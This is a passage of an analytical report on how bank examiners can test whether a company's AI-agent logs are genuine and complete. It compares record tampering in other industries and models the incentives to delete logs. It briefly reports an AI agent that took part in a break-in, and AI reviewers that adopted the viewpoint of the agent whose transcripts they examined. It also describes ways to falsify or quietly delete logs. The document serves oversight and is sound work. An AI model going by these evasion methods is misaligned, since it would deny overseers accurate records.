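The bank may be unable to read its records after a vendor's contract ends if only that vendor's software can open them. The vendor may no longer have the software or any duty to help. PYMNTS's *What Banks Can Do to Prepare for OCC Scrutiny of AI* reports advice from the law firm Polsinelli that contracts should cover audit rights and cooperation with investigations. The bank should make sure those terms last for as long as it keeps the records. It should also export the records in an open format before the contract ends, along with the vendor's usage reports. Once a year, staff could pick ten old sessions and try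 to open them without any vendor's help.

An examiner who can read the records may still be unable to reproduce what happened. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved and reproduce their behaviour. METR couldn't do this with the main model in the Hugging Face incident, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. A bank that rents its model has even less control, since the provider may retire the January version before June. The examiner must then rely on what the bank recorded at the time.

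### How US courts authenticate machine records

If the supplier's case reached a US court, the party using the log as evidence would first have to authenticate it, which means showing that it is what that party claims. Since December 2017, two additions to the *Federal Rules of Evidence* have let a party do this with a written certificate, usually without calling a technician to testify. The committee that drafted the additions wanted to avoid the expense and inconvenience of such witnesses.

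Rule 902(13) covers a record made by "an electronic process or system that produces an accurate result", if a qualified person certifies that the system does this. Judicature's *How Two New Rules for Self-Authentication Will Save You Time and Money* explains that the rule combines an older test for machine accuracy with the certificates courts already accepted for business records. The law firm Proskauer gives one of the committee's examples, a computer's automatic log of every USB device connected to it. The bank's gateway log is similar, and an engineer could certify how the gateway records each tool call.

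Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device, storage medium or file. The certificate usually shows that the copy and the original have the same hash. The bank could use Rule 902(13) for the gateway's log and Rule 902(14) for the copy it made for the supervisor.

The other side must get reasonable notice and a chance to inspect the record and the certificate, so that it can challenge them. Joseph writes in *Self Authentication of Electronic Evidence* that a Rule 902(13) certificate follows the form used for business records but doesn't need to show that the record meets the business-records test. The bank may have to meet that test separately to use a supplier's email in the log as proof that what the email says is true.

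A certificate doesn't prove that the log is complete. According to JD Supra's *Strategic Implications of Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence*, the two amendments concern only authenticity. If the bank removed three sessions, or never recorded them, and exported the other 40, an engineer could still honestly certify that each of the 40 was an exact copy of a record the gateway had made.

Authenticating a record doesn't show whether its content is true either. The court would still need the invoice and the supplier's file to find out whether the account numbers really matched.

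### What the examiner can conclude

The examiner should state how far her evidence goes instead of simply accepting or rejecting the export. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes levels of assurance for audits of AI companies, with more effort at the higher levels to rule out deception. A similar scale for agent logs could look like this, from the weakest conclusion to the strongest:

| Conclusion | Evidence needed | What could still be wrong |
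|---|---|---|
| The company supplied these files | A signed certificate and the hash of each delivered file | The company may have written the files last week |
| The files match the company's stored log | Hashes that the examiner computes from the storage itself | The company may have changed the log before she arrived |
| These events have not changed since a known time | Inclusion proofs that match a checkpoint from the witness | The company may have held back other events from the same sessions |
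| The company handed over every logged event in these sessions | All entries for the period, checked against the witness's checkpoints | Some events may never have entered the log |
| The sessions are complete against an independent record | A match with records that the company doesn't control | The outside record may not cover everything the agent did |

The strongest conclusion about whether a log is complete must name the outside record used to check it. For example, "complete against the settlement records" means that every payment in those records has a session in the log. The log could still be missing events within those sessions, or invoices that the agent rejected.

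In the invented case, the 40 sessions pass every check, so the examiner can call them complete against the settlement records. For the three sessions with rejected invoices, she can say only that the bank handed over every logged event, since there are no payments to match them against. She reports that three of the 5,100 payments over the three days have no session, and that a gateway restart probably explains why. She also knows that the agent opened the withheld memo, but not whether the memo warned about the supplier.

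These findings don't apply to the bank's other agents. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that an audit can be right about a company's best-run system and still mislead people about the rest. If the bank also used an agent to approve loans, the examiner would have to test that agent's log separately.

### Guidance for examiners and their capacity

US banking supervisors began asking detailed questions about AI agents in 2026. In April, the OCC's *Bulletin 2026-13* (2026) announced that the agencies planned to request information on how banks use AI agents. By June, AI came up in every bank examination, according to a source in CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, though supervisors were still mainly learning what banks were doing. In October, Reuters' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reported that the OCC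 and two other federal agencies were asking banks whether they could clearly track and audit agents' decisions.

The OCC published its AI framework, *Super Intelligence* (2026), on November 4. The title is the Trump administration's term for AI. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) describes it as the first AI-specific framework from a federal bank regulator. The framework has 16 components, including documentation and auditability, and internal audit. The OCC rates risk by what an agent can do, so a simple agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced one that only drafts documents. Its examples put an autonomous payment agent, like the bank's, in the highest of four risk tiers.

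National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* advises banks to keep records that would let someone reconstruct an AI system's significant actions, and to be able to preserve prompts and activity logs after an incident. But the framework creates no new requirements. An examiner can ask about a poor log, but she can't cite a departure from the framework as the sole reason for issuing a "matter requiring attention", a formal finding that a bank must correct. Crowell & Moring explain that she would need to find a violation of law or an imprudent practice that meets the regulator's test for financial risk.

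State supervisors also check what a bank tells them against other records. According to PYMNTS's *Exam Prep*, if an institution says it uses no AI, examiners may ask for its software and vendor inventories and its records of recent system changes. These records could reveal an agent that has no log.

Audit bodies have also begun to publish guidance on AI, but some of it covers subjects other than testing whether a company's agent log is genuine and complete. KPMG's *The Agentic Opportunity* (2026), a guide produced with the Institute of Internal Auditors Singapore, encourages internal auditors to help boards understand the risks of AI. A practice guide from IIA Netherlands and the audit association ISACA explains how auditors can use generative AI themselves.

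There is little public evidence on how many examiners can read an agent's log, but the general pressure on supervisors is easier to see. PYMNTS's *Watchdogs Build Their Own Agents to Keep Up* reports that the UK's Financial Conduct Authority is preparing to supervise about 60,000 more businesses for money laundering, in addition to the roughly 35,500 firms whose conduct it already regulates. It is also using AI in supervision and enforcement.

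One examiner could read the 1,200 events in the 40 sessions herself in 20 hours, at a minute per event. Reading all 180,000 events from the three days would take her 3,000 hours, or 75 working weeks, so she would need software to check more than a sample.

METR's experience shows the limits of using AI for this work. Its three investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long, and used roughly $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI to have AI agents analyse them. METR said it couldn't have done the work in time without the agents, but they made errors that it didn't notice for a while. One agent overlooked a large amount of data. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also taken part in the break-in, and they often accepted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. An examiner who used a Claude model to review the bank's Claude-based agent might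 have the same problem, so she should at least repeat part of the review with a model from another company.

Ordinary software can check the proofs and match the payments, so the bank's examiner can spend her 20 hours on the 40 sessions. She has to decide whether the agent followed the payment rule and whether clerk A should have stopped the forged invoices.

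## What happened in other industries where companies kept the records about themselves

The bank's examiner could plan her checks better if she knew how often companies tamper with agent logs. Nobody appears to have published a measured rate of tampering, and companies have kept such logs for only a short time. But stockbrokers, haulage firms, drug makers and audit firms have long kept records of their own conduct that inspectors can ask to see, and some have omitted, altered or destroyed records.

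Most figures on tampering in these industries count the cases inspectors caught. To measure how common tampering is, inspectors would have to choose companies at random and find nearly all of it. Instead, they often inspect companies they already suspect, and they miss the best forgeries.

### Brokers' messages on private phones

Rule 17a-4 requires US broker-dealers to keep their business communications and produce them on request, and investment advisers have a similar duty. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Collects $390 Million in Latest Crack Down on Off-Channel Communications* (2024) quotes the SEC's view that such records are "the primary means of monitoring compliance" with securities law.

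A firm's software automatically archives what employees send through company email and chat. Many employees instead discussed business on WhatsApp or by text message on their own phones, which regulators call "off-channel" communication. Those messages never entered the archive, so it was incomplete even though nobody had altered it. In one round of 12 cases, firms admitted that senior managers, who were supposed to prevent this, had also used unapproved channels, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC hits nearly a dozen firms with $88M in penalties*. The SEC said the missing messages had hindered its investigations.

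An archive can't show which private messages are missing from it. Investigators have to find them on an employee's phone or get them from the other person in the conversation. Some firms looked for the gaps themselves and received lower penalties because they reported them to the SEC. The investment bank Qatalyst Partners paid no penalty. In a later round, one firm that reported itself paid $600,000, while the others generally paid between $4 million and $12 million, according to BCLP's *SEC Off-Channel Communications Enforcement Sweep Continues*.

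Finance Magnates reports that the campaign began in December 2021 with JPMorgan, which paid $200 million. The SEC (2024) reported that it had charged more than 100 firms and imposed more than $2 billion in penalties. More than 70 of those firms and $600 million of the penalties came in the 2024 fiscal year. A further 12 firms settled in January 2025 for just over $63 million. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) gives the SEC's later total since the 2022 fiscal year as $2.3 billion and 95 actions, each of which can cover several firms. Compliance Week's *SEC, CFTC off-channel communications penalties* gives a higher figure, nearly $3.6 billion, because it includes penalties from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives.

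These totals don't show what share of firms broke the rule, or what share of messages went missing. The SEC supervises thousands of brokers and advisers and chose which to investigate. Still, the 16 firms that settled in 2022 included Barclays, Bank of America, Goldman Sachs and UBS, so the problem wasn't confined to firms with small compliance departments.

Settling firms also had to hire an independent consultant to review how they handled electronic messages. Akin's *SEC Fines 16 Firms More Than $81 Million for Off-Channel Communications* says the SEC imposed this condition more and more often. Akin thought the SEC wanted companies to accept texting as part of modern business and find ways to archive it. A ban on texting is hard to enforce if clients prefer to text.

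The campaign then lost political support. In January 2025, White & Case's *SEC Announces Possible Last Wave of Off-Channel Communications Enforcement Actions* predicted that it might end under the new administration. The SEC's current leadership has since criticised the cases, saying that they identified no direct harm to investors. The SEC could penalise a firm without proving that any missing message concealed a fraud. The lack of identified harm is still weak evidence that there was none, because investigators would have looked for it in the missing messages.

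### Tachographs in European trucks

Most heavy trucks in the EU must carry a tachograph, a device that records how long the driver drives and rests. The haulage company must keep the records for at least a year and hand them over when a control officer asks. The rules are meant to keep tired drivers off the road, but both the driver and the company can earn more if the truck keeps moving.

A driver can use a colleague's card, or put a magnet on the sensor at the gearbox so that the tachograph records a rest while the truck is moving. A company can pay a workshop to install a hidden switch. Officers look for broken seals and unexpected parts, and compare the records with toll data and fuel receipts. If the tachograph shows a truck at rest in Lyon when a toll gate recorded it near Turin, one of the records is wrong.

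The EU publishes more detailed figures than the other regulators. Member states checked 111.7 million working days in 2021 and 2022 and found about 3.03 million offences, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2024). About 12% of the offences concerned the recording equipment, but this includes broken devices. An accompanying Commission staff document counts manipulation and misuse separately for roadside checks, where they made up 6% of the offences found, up from 4% in the previous two years.

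If that share applies to all 1.53 million roadside offences, officers found about 92,000 cases of manipulation or misuse, or one for roughly every 800 working days they checked. This is closer to a rate than anything the SEC has published, but it isn't the share of truckers who cheat. It may be too high if officers pick out suspicious trucks, or too low if they miss well-hidden devices. One driver can also commit several offences.

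Differences between countries suggest that the figures depend heavily on how authorities check. Detected offences of all kinds ranged from 0.08 per 100 working days in Latvia to 12.40 in Cyprus. Drivers in Cyprus are unlikely to break the rules 155 times as often as drivers in Latvia. In Malta, manipulation and misuse made up 39% of roadside offences, but the staff document lists only 22 vehicles checked there.

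Equipment offences found at companies' premises, again counting faults and manipulation together, rose from 26,926 to 192,810 in two years. Much of the rise may reflect extra checks. The Netherlands checked more than nine times as many drivers at premises as before, and equipment accounted for 53% of the offences found there. Across the EU, missing driving-time records made up 35% of offences found at premises, and equipment offences made up 13%.

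Checks at companies' premises found 3.81 offences per 100 working days, compared with 2.11 at the roadside. The Commission concludes that checks at premises are more efficient. One likely reason is that an officer at a company's office can compare many drivers' records over a longer period, while an officer at the roadside sees a single truck.

The EU has long required approved types of tachograph, which approved workshops must install and seal. Newer "smart" tachographs also record the truck's position by satellite, and can send a signal to a nearby officer if, for example, the power has been cut. According to the European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2024)405* (2024), this warning of possible manipulation helps officers choose which vehicles to stop. They still have to inspect the truck to prove an offence. Only 2% of the vehicles checked in 2021 and 2022 had a smart tachograph, so the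 published figures can't show whether it has reduced cheating.

The authorities' capacity to read the data fell over the same period. Member states had 17,081 officers trained to analyse digital records, down from 20,058, and 8,336 analysis devices, down from 13,031. An earlier Commission report, which the European Parliament summarises, had noted a marked rise in manipulation offences and a greater need for training. In July 2024, the EU adopted training rules that cover detecting manipulation (Official Journal of the European Union, 2024).

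### Electronic logging devices in American trucks

In the US, most long-distance truck drivers must record their hours with an electronic logging device (ELD), which connects to the engine. The trucking company keeps the records for six months and must show them to inspectors. Until recently, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), the regulator, let manufacturers add a device to its approved list by certifying it themselves.

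Drivers can falsify a log by recording a work trip as private use of the truck. A newer method involves the vendor of the logging device. Overdrive's *Brakes, tires, no medical card among top Roadcheck violations* describes a driver calling an overseas office, which gets into the stored data and produces a clean log. Some vendors cold-called trucking companies to offer this service, according to CCJ's *FMCSA overhauls ELD vetting after logs-tampering craze*. Because the trucking company pays for the device, a dishonest vendor can offer falsified logs as part of its service.

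Land Line (2026), a truckers' magazine, reports 58,382 violations for falsified duty records in 2025, the second most common driver violation. Roadcheck, a three-day inspection campaign across North America, is a better basis for comparison. Its inspectors carried out 53,271 driver inspections in May 2026. They found 266 false records serious enough to take a driver off the road and ordered drivers off the road 146 times for tampering with a device, according to FleetOwner's *CVSA releases 2026 Roadcheck results highlighting vehicle and driver violations* (2026). The false records amount to about 0.5% of inspections and the tampering orders to about 0.3%.

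The true share of tampered devices is probably higher. The organisers had announced the dates and the focus on tampering in February (Overdrive, *ELD tampering in crosshairs for CVSA’s annual Roadcheck blitz*, 2026), so drivers who cheat could stay off the road on those days. Inspectors had also had mixed success spotting logs altered on a vendor's server. The number of violations doesn't show how many drivers cheated, because one inspection can find several. Overdrive reports 281 cheating violations from 115 driver inspections in Arizona.

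FMCSA announced a stricter vetting process in December 2025. The agency now checks a vendor's contact details, technical specifications and pictures of the device, and compares each application with its list of revoked devices. It told Transport Topics (*FMCSA Toughens ELD Certification Process*) that the old process had let vendors register revoked devices again. Trucking associations complained that vendors did this under new business names, according to Trucknews' *FMCSA outlines new plan to stop ELD cheating*. Bulk Transporter's *FMCSA overhauls flawed ELD vetting process* (2025) reports 62 additions to the revoked list in 2025, while Transport Topics reported that FMCSA had removed 25 devices for failing federal requirements. The two figures may cover different kinds of removal.

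The overhaul still lets manufacturers certify their own devices, which weakens it. An industry expert quoted by Heavy Duty Trucking calls the agency's part "procedural rather than technical". Canada requires an approved third party to test each device, and US trucking associations want the same requirement in the US. Testing would keep out badly made devices, but a vendor could pass the test and later alter records on its server. The alteration could be detected if the device sent regular checkpoints to a witness, as described earlier for the bank's log.

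### Deleted test results in drug factories

A drug manufacturer tests its own products and keeps the results. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires complete data from the tests on each batch, and its inspectors can read and copy the records. Since 1997, the regulation 21 CFR Part 11 has required electronic systems for such records to keep a secure, time-stamped audit trail. The trail must show who created, changed or deleted an entry and when, and a change must not hide the earlier entry.

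If a batch fails a purity test, a laboratory analyst could test more samples until one passes, then report only that result, a practice known as "testing into compliance". Analysts have also deleted failed results or set a computer's clock back to make a new test look like the original. Managers make this easier when they leave the audit trail off or let the whole laboratory share an administrator's login.

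FDA inspectors find such cases by comparing the official results with the files on the laboratory's instruments. An unexplained gap in the run numbers, or a "trial" test minutes before the official one, can reveal that the laboratory discarded a failed result. Inspectors also check the rubbish, and in late 2022 they found bags of torn-up quality records at an Intas Pharmaceuticals factory in India, where an analyst admitted pouring acid on some of the papers. The company stopped production there, which contributed to a shortage of the cancer drug cisplatin in the US. A regulator may be reluctant to shut down a company that destroys records if people depend on its products.

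In other cases, employees have exposed false records. Dinesh Thakur, a manager at the generic drug company Ranbaxy, told the FDA in 2005 that the company had invented test data. Even with an insider's information, the case took until 2013, when Ranbaxy's US subsidiary pleaded guilty to selling substandard drugs and making false statements to the FDA, and agreed to pay $500 million.

The FDA publishes warning letters that describe such findings, but they do not show how often factories tamper with data, because the agency chooses which factories to inspect partly by risk and the letters cover only problems it considers serious. In May 2025, the agency said it found serious deficiencies more than twice as often in foreign factories as in domestic ones. That comparison includes dirty equipment and poor procedures as well as false data.

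The announcement also promised more unannounced inspections abroad. Foreign factories had often received weeks of notice, which a factory can use to alter its records, while most US factories received none. FDA guidance from 2018 had already recommended that staff review audit trails regularly and that companies give administrator rights to someone who isn't responsible for the records' content, which would keep analysts from turning the audit trails off.

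### Arthur Andersen and the Enron papers

Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, audited Enron, an energy company that had hidden large debts. An audit firm keeps working papers that show what it checked and why it accepted the client's accounts. In October 2001, as the SEC began to ask about Enron, an Andersen lawyer reminded the audit team of the firm's document policy, which told staff to discard drafts and other papers they didn't need. Team members in Houston then shredded large quantities of paper and deleted emails. They stopped on November 9, the day after the SEC subpoenaed the firm.

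Andersen itself told the authorities about the destruction in January 2002. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing an official proceeding that June, and it gave up auditing public companies. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005 because the judge's instructions had let the jury convict without finding that Andersen knew it was doing wrong or had a particular proceeding in mind. By then, the firm had only a few hundred of its 28,000 US employees left.

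The court noted that companies commonly have document policies partly to keep information from others, including the government, and that a manager ordinarily does nothing wrong by telling staff to follow a valid policy. A deletion schedule is therefore a convenient cover for destroying records, because an examiner has to show why the company applied it when it did.

Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created new crimes for destroying records. It also set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects audit firms. Auditors of public companies must now keep their working papers for seven years. Once an audit file is complete, they may add to it but not remove anything from it, and they must record who made each addition, when and why.

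Tampering continued under the new rules. In 2016, the PCAOB fined Deloitte's Brazilian firm $8 million for offences that included altering working papers before an inspection and lying to investigators. In 2019, KPMG paid $50 million to the SEC after senior staff obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect and used them to review and revise the working papers for those audits. These cases don't show how common tampering is either, but they support the earlier advice that an examiner should choose some sessions at short notice.

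### How agent logs compare

The table compares these records with the invented bank's log.

| Records | Volume | Copies or evidence held by others | How easily someone notices a gap | Who supplies the recorder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brokers' messages | Very large, much of it trivial | The other person's phone | Rarely, because nobody counts private messages | Archiving vendors, whose software can't see private phones |
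| Truck drivers' hours | One record per driver per day | Tolls, fuel receipts, cameras | Fairly easily, because a truck that moved must have had a driver | Approved makers in the EU; self-certified vendors in the US |
| Drug test data | Many files per batch | Samples that the factory keeps | Sometimes, from gaps in the instrument's run numbers | Makers of laboratory instruments and software |
| Audit working papers | Thousands of pages per audit | Some emails and papers at the client | Rarely for drafts, which only the audit team knows about | The audit firm, with bought software |
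| The bank's agent log | 60,000 events a day | Settlement records, provider's usage totals | Easily for a payment, hardly for a rejected invoice | The bank, with parts from cloud and AI companies |

The brokers' case resembles that of an employee who does bank business through a personal AI account. It is a poor guide to the payment agent because the bank can force every payment call through its gateway, whereas a broker can't record every conversation on its employees' phones. The SEC's investigators also had an advantage because the person who received a text might still have it, while under zero data retention (ZDR) the provider discards its copy of the agent's conversation.

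Trucks leave more physical traces than software. An officer who doubts a tachograph can look at the odometer or stop the truck, but a rejected invoice may leave no trace outside the bank. A driver with a magnet also falsifies only one truck's record, while one change in the bank's settings can affect all 2,000 sessions a day. The share of inspections that found a tampered device therefore can't be used to estimate the share of banks, or of sessions, with a false log. EU authorities can also approve one type of tachograph for thousands of trucks, but companies build their agent logs in too many ways for anyone to approve them all as a single design.

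Pharmaceutical testing is the closest technical match to agent logging, because both involve software logs, administrator rights and results that someone may want to delete. The bank's staff could resubmit a rejected invoice until the agent approved it and then delete the earlier sessions, much as an analyst retests a sample until it passes. The analogy fails when an inspector wants to repeat the work. A laboratory can often retest a stored sample of the drug, but replaying an agent's session may not reproduce the original decision.

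Andersen's staff spent more than two weeks shredding paper, and many people knew about it. A bank can destroy an encryption key with only one command and perhaps a week's wait, so fewer people would have a chance to object. Unlike the bank, Andersen was supposed to be the independent check on Enron. Enron had paid it $52 million in 2000, about half of it for work other than the audit. The bank in the example also pays the audit firm that acts as the witness for its checkpoints. A second witness that the bank doesn't pay, such as its supervisor, would make it harder for the bank and its auditor to hide a change together.

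What happened with the ELD vendors could also happen with companies that sell logging and monitoring software for agents. The software records the conduct of the businesses that buy it, and some of them may prefer a log they can alter to look better. There is no public evidence that any vendor of agent-logging software has offered this, but an examiner should still find out who can edit events on a vendor's servers.

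Supervisors could produce a first measured rate themselves by choosing 50 banks at random, picking 300 agent payments at each from settlement records, and asking for the matching sessions by the next day. This would show how many banks had large gaps in their logs, but not why. To also measure how often logs were altered, supervisors would need checkpoints that an outside witness had received before anyone knew which payments would be chosen.

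## Why a company might delete or alter its logs, and what counters it

A gap in a bank's log may be accidental. If it is deliberate, the bank could have recorded little from the start, deleted records early under a lawful schedule, or destroyed or altered them after it learned of trouble. An examiner may lack the same evidence in each case, but the law treats the three choices very differently.

### Recording little, deleting early and destroying evidence

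The easiest way for a company to avoid awkward evidence is never to create it. The bank could keep OpenTelemetry's default settings, which leave the amount and account of each payment out of its log. It could also log payments but not record when a clerk overruled a warning. This is legal unless a rule requires those records, and the bank could give respectable reasons, such as privacy. The law professor Chris Sanchirico (2004), in *Evidence Tampering*, nevertheless counts preventing the creation of documents as tampering, along with destroying and fabricating them. He acknowledges that the law doesn't punish everything on his list, and that the line between tampering and legitimately producing evidence is fine, if it exists at all.

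A deletion schedule removes records before anyone asks for them. The GDPR requires some limit, but a company can choose a period that suits it. In *Lewy v. Remington Arms* (1988), a rifle maker had discarded customer complaints and gun inspection reports after three years. A US appeals court told the trial judge to consider whether that period was reasonable for such records, whether similar complaints had come in, and whether the company had adopted the policy in bad faith. By that test, a bank that had received several complaints about forged invoices would struggle to defend deleting its payment session logs after 60 days.

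A company that destroys or alters records after it learns of trouble usually breaks the law, even if nobody has asked for them yet. New York Legal Ethics cites a 1956 decision holding that destroying documents to keep them from a grand jury is obstruction of justice, whether or not anyone has served a subpoena.

The date of a decision to delete logs can therefore matter more than the method. Suppose a clerk warns the bank's head of accounts payable on March 2 that several January invoices look forged. On March 3, somebody shortens the retention period from 18 months to 30 days. That night the software deletes the January sessions along with all others older than 30 days. An examiner who sees only the current schedule might think the deletion was routine, so she should ask for every earlier version, including when each change was made and by whom.

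### A simple model of the decision

Suppose the bank has a damaging log and is deciding whether to keep it. Keeping it costs `L`, the liability that the log will help to prove. If the bank destroys the log, someone detects this with probability `d`, and the bank pays `S`. This is the total cost of being caught, including any liability that a court still imposes for the original payments. If nobody detects the destruction, the bank pays `rL`, where `r` is the share of the liability that other evidence still proves. Destruction does not pay when:

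`dS + (1 - d)rL > L`

Solving for `S` gives the penalty that the law needs to exceed:

`S > L(1 - (1 - d)r) / d`

The table uses an invented liability of $10 million.

| Chance of detection | Necessary penalty if other evidence proves 30% of the liability | Necessary penalty if it proves 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $73 million | $28 million |
| 50% | $17 million | $12 million |
| 90% | $10.8 million | $10.2 million |

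When detection is better, a far smaller penalty is enough to deter deletion. Outside evidence, such as settlement records, helps most when detection is unlikely. But unless that evidence proves the whole liability, the total penalty `S` must be larger than the liability `L`, however likely detection is. If a log would cost a bank $10 million and the total penalty for destroying it were $5 million, the bank would destroy it even if it were certain to be caught.

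The model treats the bank as one person, but the people involved have different interests. The head of accounts payable may lose his job if the log shows that he ignored the clerk's warning, so he may want it deleted even if that costs the bank a fortune. A fine on the bank would hardly affect him. The administrator who has to delete the log has reason to refuse, because he gains nothing if the bank saves $10 million and could go to prison.

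The model also omits reputation. Clients might leave a bank that lost money to forged invoices, but more might leave one that destroyed the evidence, and that bank's supervisor would trust it less for years. Nobody in the bank knows the values of `d` or `L` when deciding whether to delete a log, so a frightened manager may delete one that would have cleared him.

### Why harsher penalties can backfire

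The bank can also change `d` by covering its tracks. In *Detection Avoidance*, Sanchirico (2006) argues that any penalty discourages the offence but also encourages those who still commit it to spend more on hiding it. The same is true of a penalty for hiding the offence.

Suppose `d`, the chance of detection, is 10%, and the bank can halve it by spending $1 million on a more careful forgery. If `S` is $20 million, halving `d` saves the bank $850,000 on average, which is less than the careful forgery costs. If the law raises `S` to $80 million, a crude deletion costs $10.7 million on average, more than the $10 million for keeping the log. But halving `d` now saves $3.85 million, so destroying the log with the careful forgery costs about $7.9 million in total, which is less than keeping it.

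If legislators also punish the cover-up of the cover-up, offenders have a reason to hide that as well. In theory, each layer of concealment should carry a higher penalty than the one before. Courts can't do this in practice because they can rarely tell the layers apart, and Sanchirico notes that the US sentencing guidelines suggest lower penalties for the later layers.

Harsh penalties for destroying logs can also encourage companies to record less. With `S` at $20 million and `d` at 10%, a bank with a damaging log can destroy it at an average cost of $4.7 million. With `S` at $80 million, a bank without the skill to forge carefully does better to keep the log and pay $10 million. A bank that never recorded the sessions pays $3 million in either case, so the harsher penalty raises the extra cost of having a damaging log from $1.7 million to $7 million. If the bank expects to face this situation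 once in 20 years, the average extra cost rises from $85,000 to $350,000 a year.

The bank has to weigh the harm a log can do against its benefits. The bank can use a log to prove that a supplier's complaint is false, help recover a double payment and show a supervisor that its controls work. It also can't know in January which of that month's 60,000 sessions will later hurt it and which will help.

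According to Sanchirico, earlier scholars complained that rules aimed at pending or imminent lawsuits merely push tampering "upstream", towards the time of the original events. He thinks this concern may be misplaced, because they judge the rules by how well trials uncover the past, while he cares more about how the rules influence everyday conduct. A bank that can't easily erase a mistake has more reason to check its invoices properly. This is a good argument for punishing late destruction, but a weaker one for leaving early choices about software logs alone, because a single setting can exclude every overruled warning and keep everything that makes the bank look careful. Harsh penalties for destroying a log therefore need to come with a duty to record specific events.

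Sanchirico would keep penalties for tampering but rely more on investigative procedures that make further effort at concealment less effective. If concealment only takes more work, offenders may work harder. For example, if the bank has to keep three copies of its log in its own accounts, a determined manager deletes all three. If an outside witness already has a checkpoint, further work inside the bank can't produce an altered log that matches it. His argument is mainly theoretical, and he wrote it long before companies had AI agents, but it fits a log whose owner controls almost everything except what outsiders hold.

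### Ten countermeasures

The table shows where each measure enters the model and which of the company's choices it can influence.

| Measure | Effect in the model | Choices it can influence |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Rule 37(e) | Raises `S` if a judge finds intent | Destruction |
| 18 U.S.C. 1519 | Adds prison for individuals | Destruction and alteration |
| Presumption against a company without a required log | Raises `r` | All three |
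| Fixed penalty for gaps | Adds a cost that needs no proof of intent | All three |
| Outside custodian | Raises `r` and `d` | Early deletion and destruction |
| Separation of duties | Raises `d` | Destruction and alteration |
| Whistleblower rewards | Raise `d` | Mainly destruction and alteration |
| Surprise checks | Raise `d` | All three |
| Insurance conditions | Reduce the cost of keeping the log | All three |
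| Loss of model access | Adds an immediate cost when logging stops | Recording little |

None of these measures has a published success rate for agent logs, so the evidence for them comes from other kinds of records or from the logic of the model.

### Court sanctions and criminal law

Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers electronic evidence that a party should have kept for a lawsuit in a US federal court. It applies if the evidence is lost because the party failed to take reasonable steps to keep it, and nobody can restore or replace it. If the loss harms the other side, the judge may order measures no greater than necessary to cure the harm, such as allowing that side to present evidence about the missing log. The judge may impose harsher measures only after finding that the party intended to deprive the other side of the evidence. These measures are presuming that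 the lost records were unfavourable, telling the jury that it may or must do so, and deciding the case against the party.

Before the rule took effect in December 2015, several appeals courts had accepted negligence as enough for such a presumption in at least some circumstances, according to *Rule 37(e)* (2015), an article in the journal Judicature. The rule ended this for electronic records but not for physical evidence.

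The intent requirement protects a company that loses a log through a software fault, but it also lowers `d`. If a supplier's lawyer has a 50% chance of noticing the missing sessions, and a judge then has a 20% chance of finding intent, `d` is only 10%.

An adverse presumption is also a mild punishment for a guilty company. At worst, the bank loses a case that the log would have made it lose anyway, so `S` is no greater than `L`. In the model, a penalty that size can't deter destruction while `r` is below 1. Sanchirico makes the same point about all sanctions that work by raising the chance of losing the original case. To deter destruction, the court has to add a further penalty, such as making the bank pay the other side's legal costs.

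Employees who tamper with records can also face up to 20 years in prison, a punishment the company can't take on for them. Section 1519 of Title 18 of the US Code, part of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act that followed the Andersen affair, makes it a crime to knowingly destroy, alter or falsify a record with intent to obstruct a matter within a federal agency's jurisdiction. *Criminal Sanctions for Spoliation* explains that the act's provisions can reach people who shred documents before any investigation exists. Section 1512(c) also covers altering or destroying records, but it applies only to official proceedings.

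Section 1519 also covers false entries, so an employee who logged a clerk's approval that never happened, in order to mislead a federal supervisor, could be guilty. It does not require anyone to make an entry. Its main use against dishonest managers is to frighten the administrator whose help they need. Prosecutors have to prove intent beyond reasonable doubt, which is difficult if the deletion followed a schedule. The later cases of altered audit papers show that the threat of prison doesn't deter everyone, though we can't know how many people it has deterred.

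### Presumptions and fixed penalties

A supervisor could adopt a stricter rule than Rule 37(e). If the bank could not produce a required session, for whatever reason, the supervisor would presume that the agent had made the payment without the necessary checks, unless the bank could prove otherwise from other records. This presumption would push `r` towards 1, so losing the log would save the bank almost nothing. The rule would also work against a bank that never recorded the session, provided it listed what a log must contain.

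Courts have sometimes gone almost this far. In a 2005 order that Sanchirico cites, a Florida court shifted the burden of proof to the investment bank Morgan Stanley to punish it for stonewalling over evidence. A jury then awarded the other side more than $1.4 billion, but an appeals court overturned the award because of how that side had proved its losses. The case shows that shifting the burden can be powerful, but also that it may decide a dispute with little regard to what happened.

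Some legal scholars object to telling juries they may draw conclusions from missing evidence, because evidence may be missing for many reasons and the instruction can prejudice jurors. They would have judges award money or treat a particular fact as settled instead. The objection is weaker for a bank supervisor, who can investigate why the evidence is missing.

A presumption has no effect on an altered log that looks complete. It also leaves a guilty bank no worse off than if it had kept the log, so a further penalty is needed. A fixed penalty for each gap would be easier to impose than a sanction for deliberate destruction, because the examiner would only have to show that sessions are missing. In the earlier example with `S` at $20 million, destroying the log saves the bank $5.3 million on average. If reconciliation reveals the gap 90% of the time, an added penalty of $6 million would remove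 that saving.

That penalty would ruin an honest company that lost records because its gateway restarted. The regulator could base the penalty on the number of missing sessions and greatly reduce it for a company that reports the gap within a day. A dishonest company might then report a deliberate deletion as a software fault, so the regulator should reduce the penalty only if error messages and outside records support the explanation. The SEC set a precedent by imposing lower penalties on brokers that reported missing messages themselves, but this does not show how many other brokers came forward because of the lower penalties.

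### Outsiders, insiders and surprise

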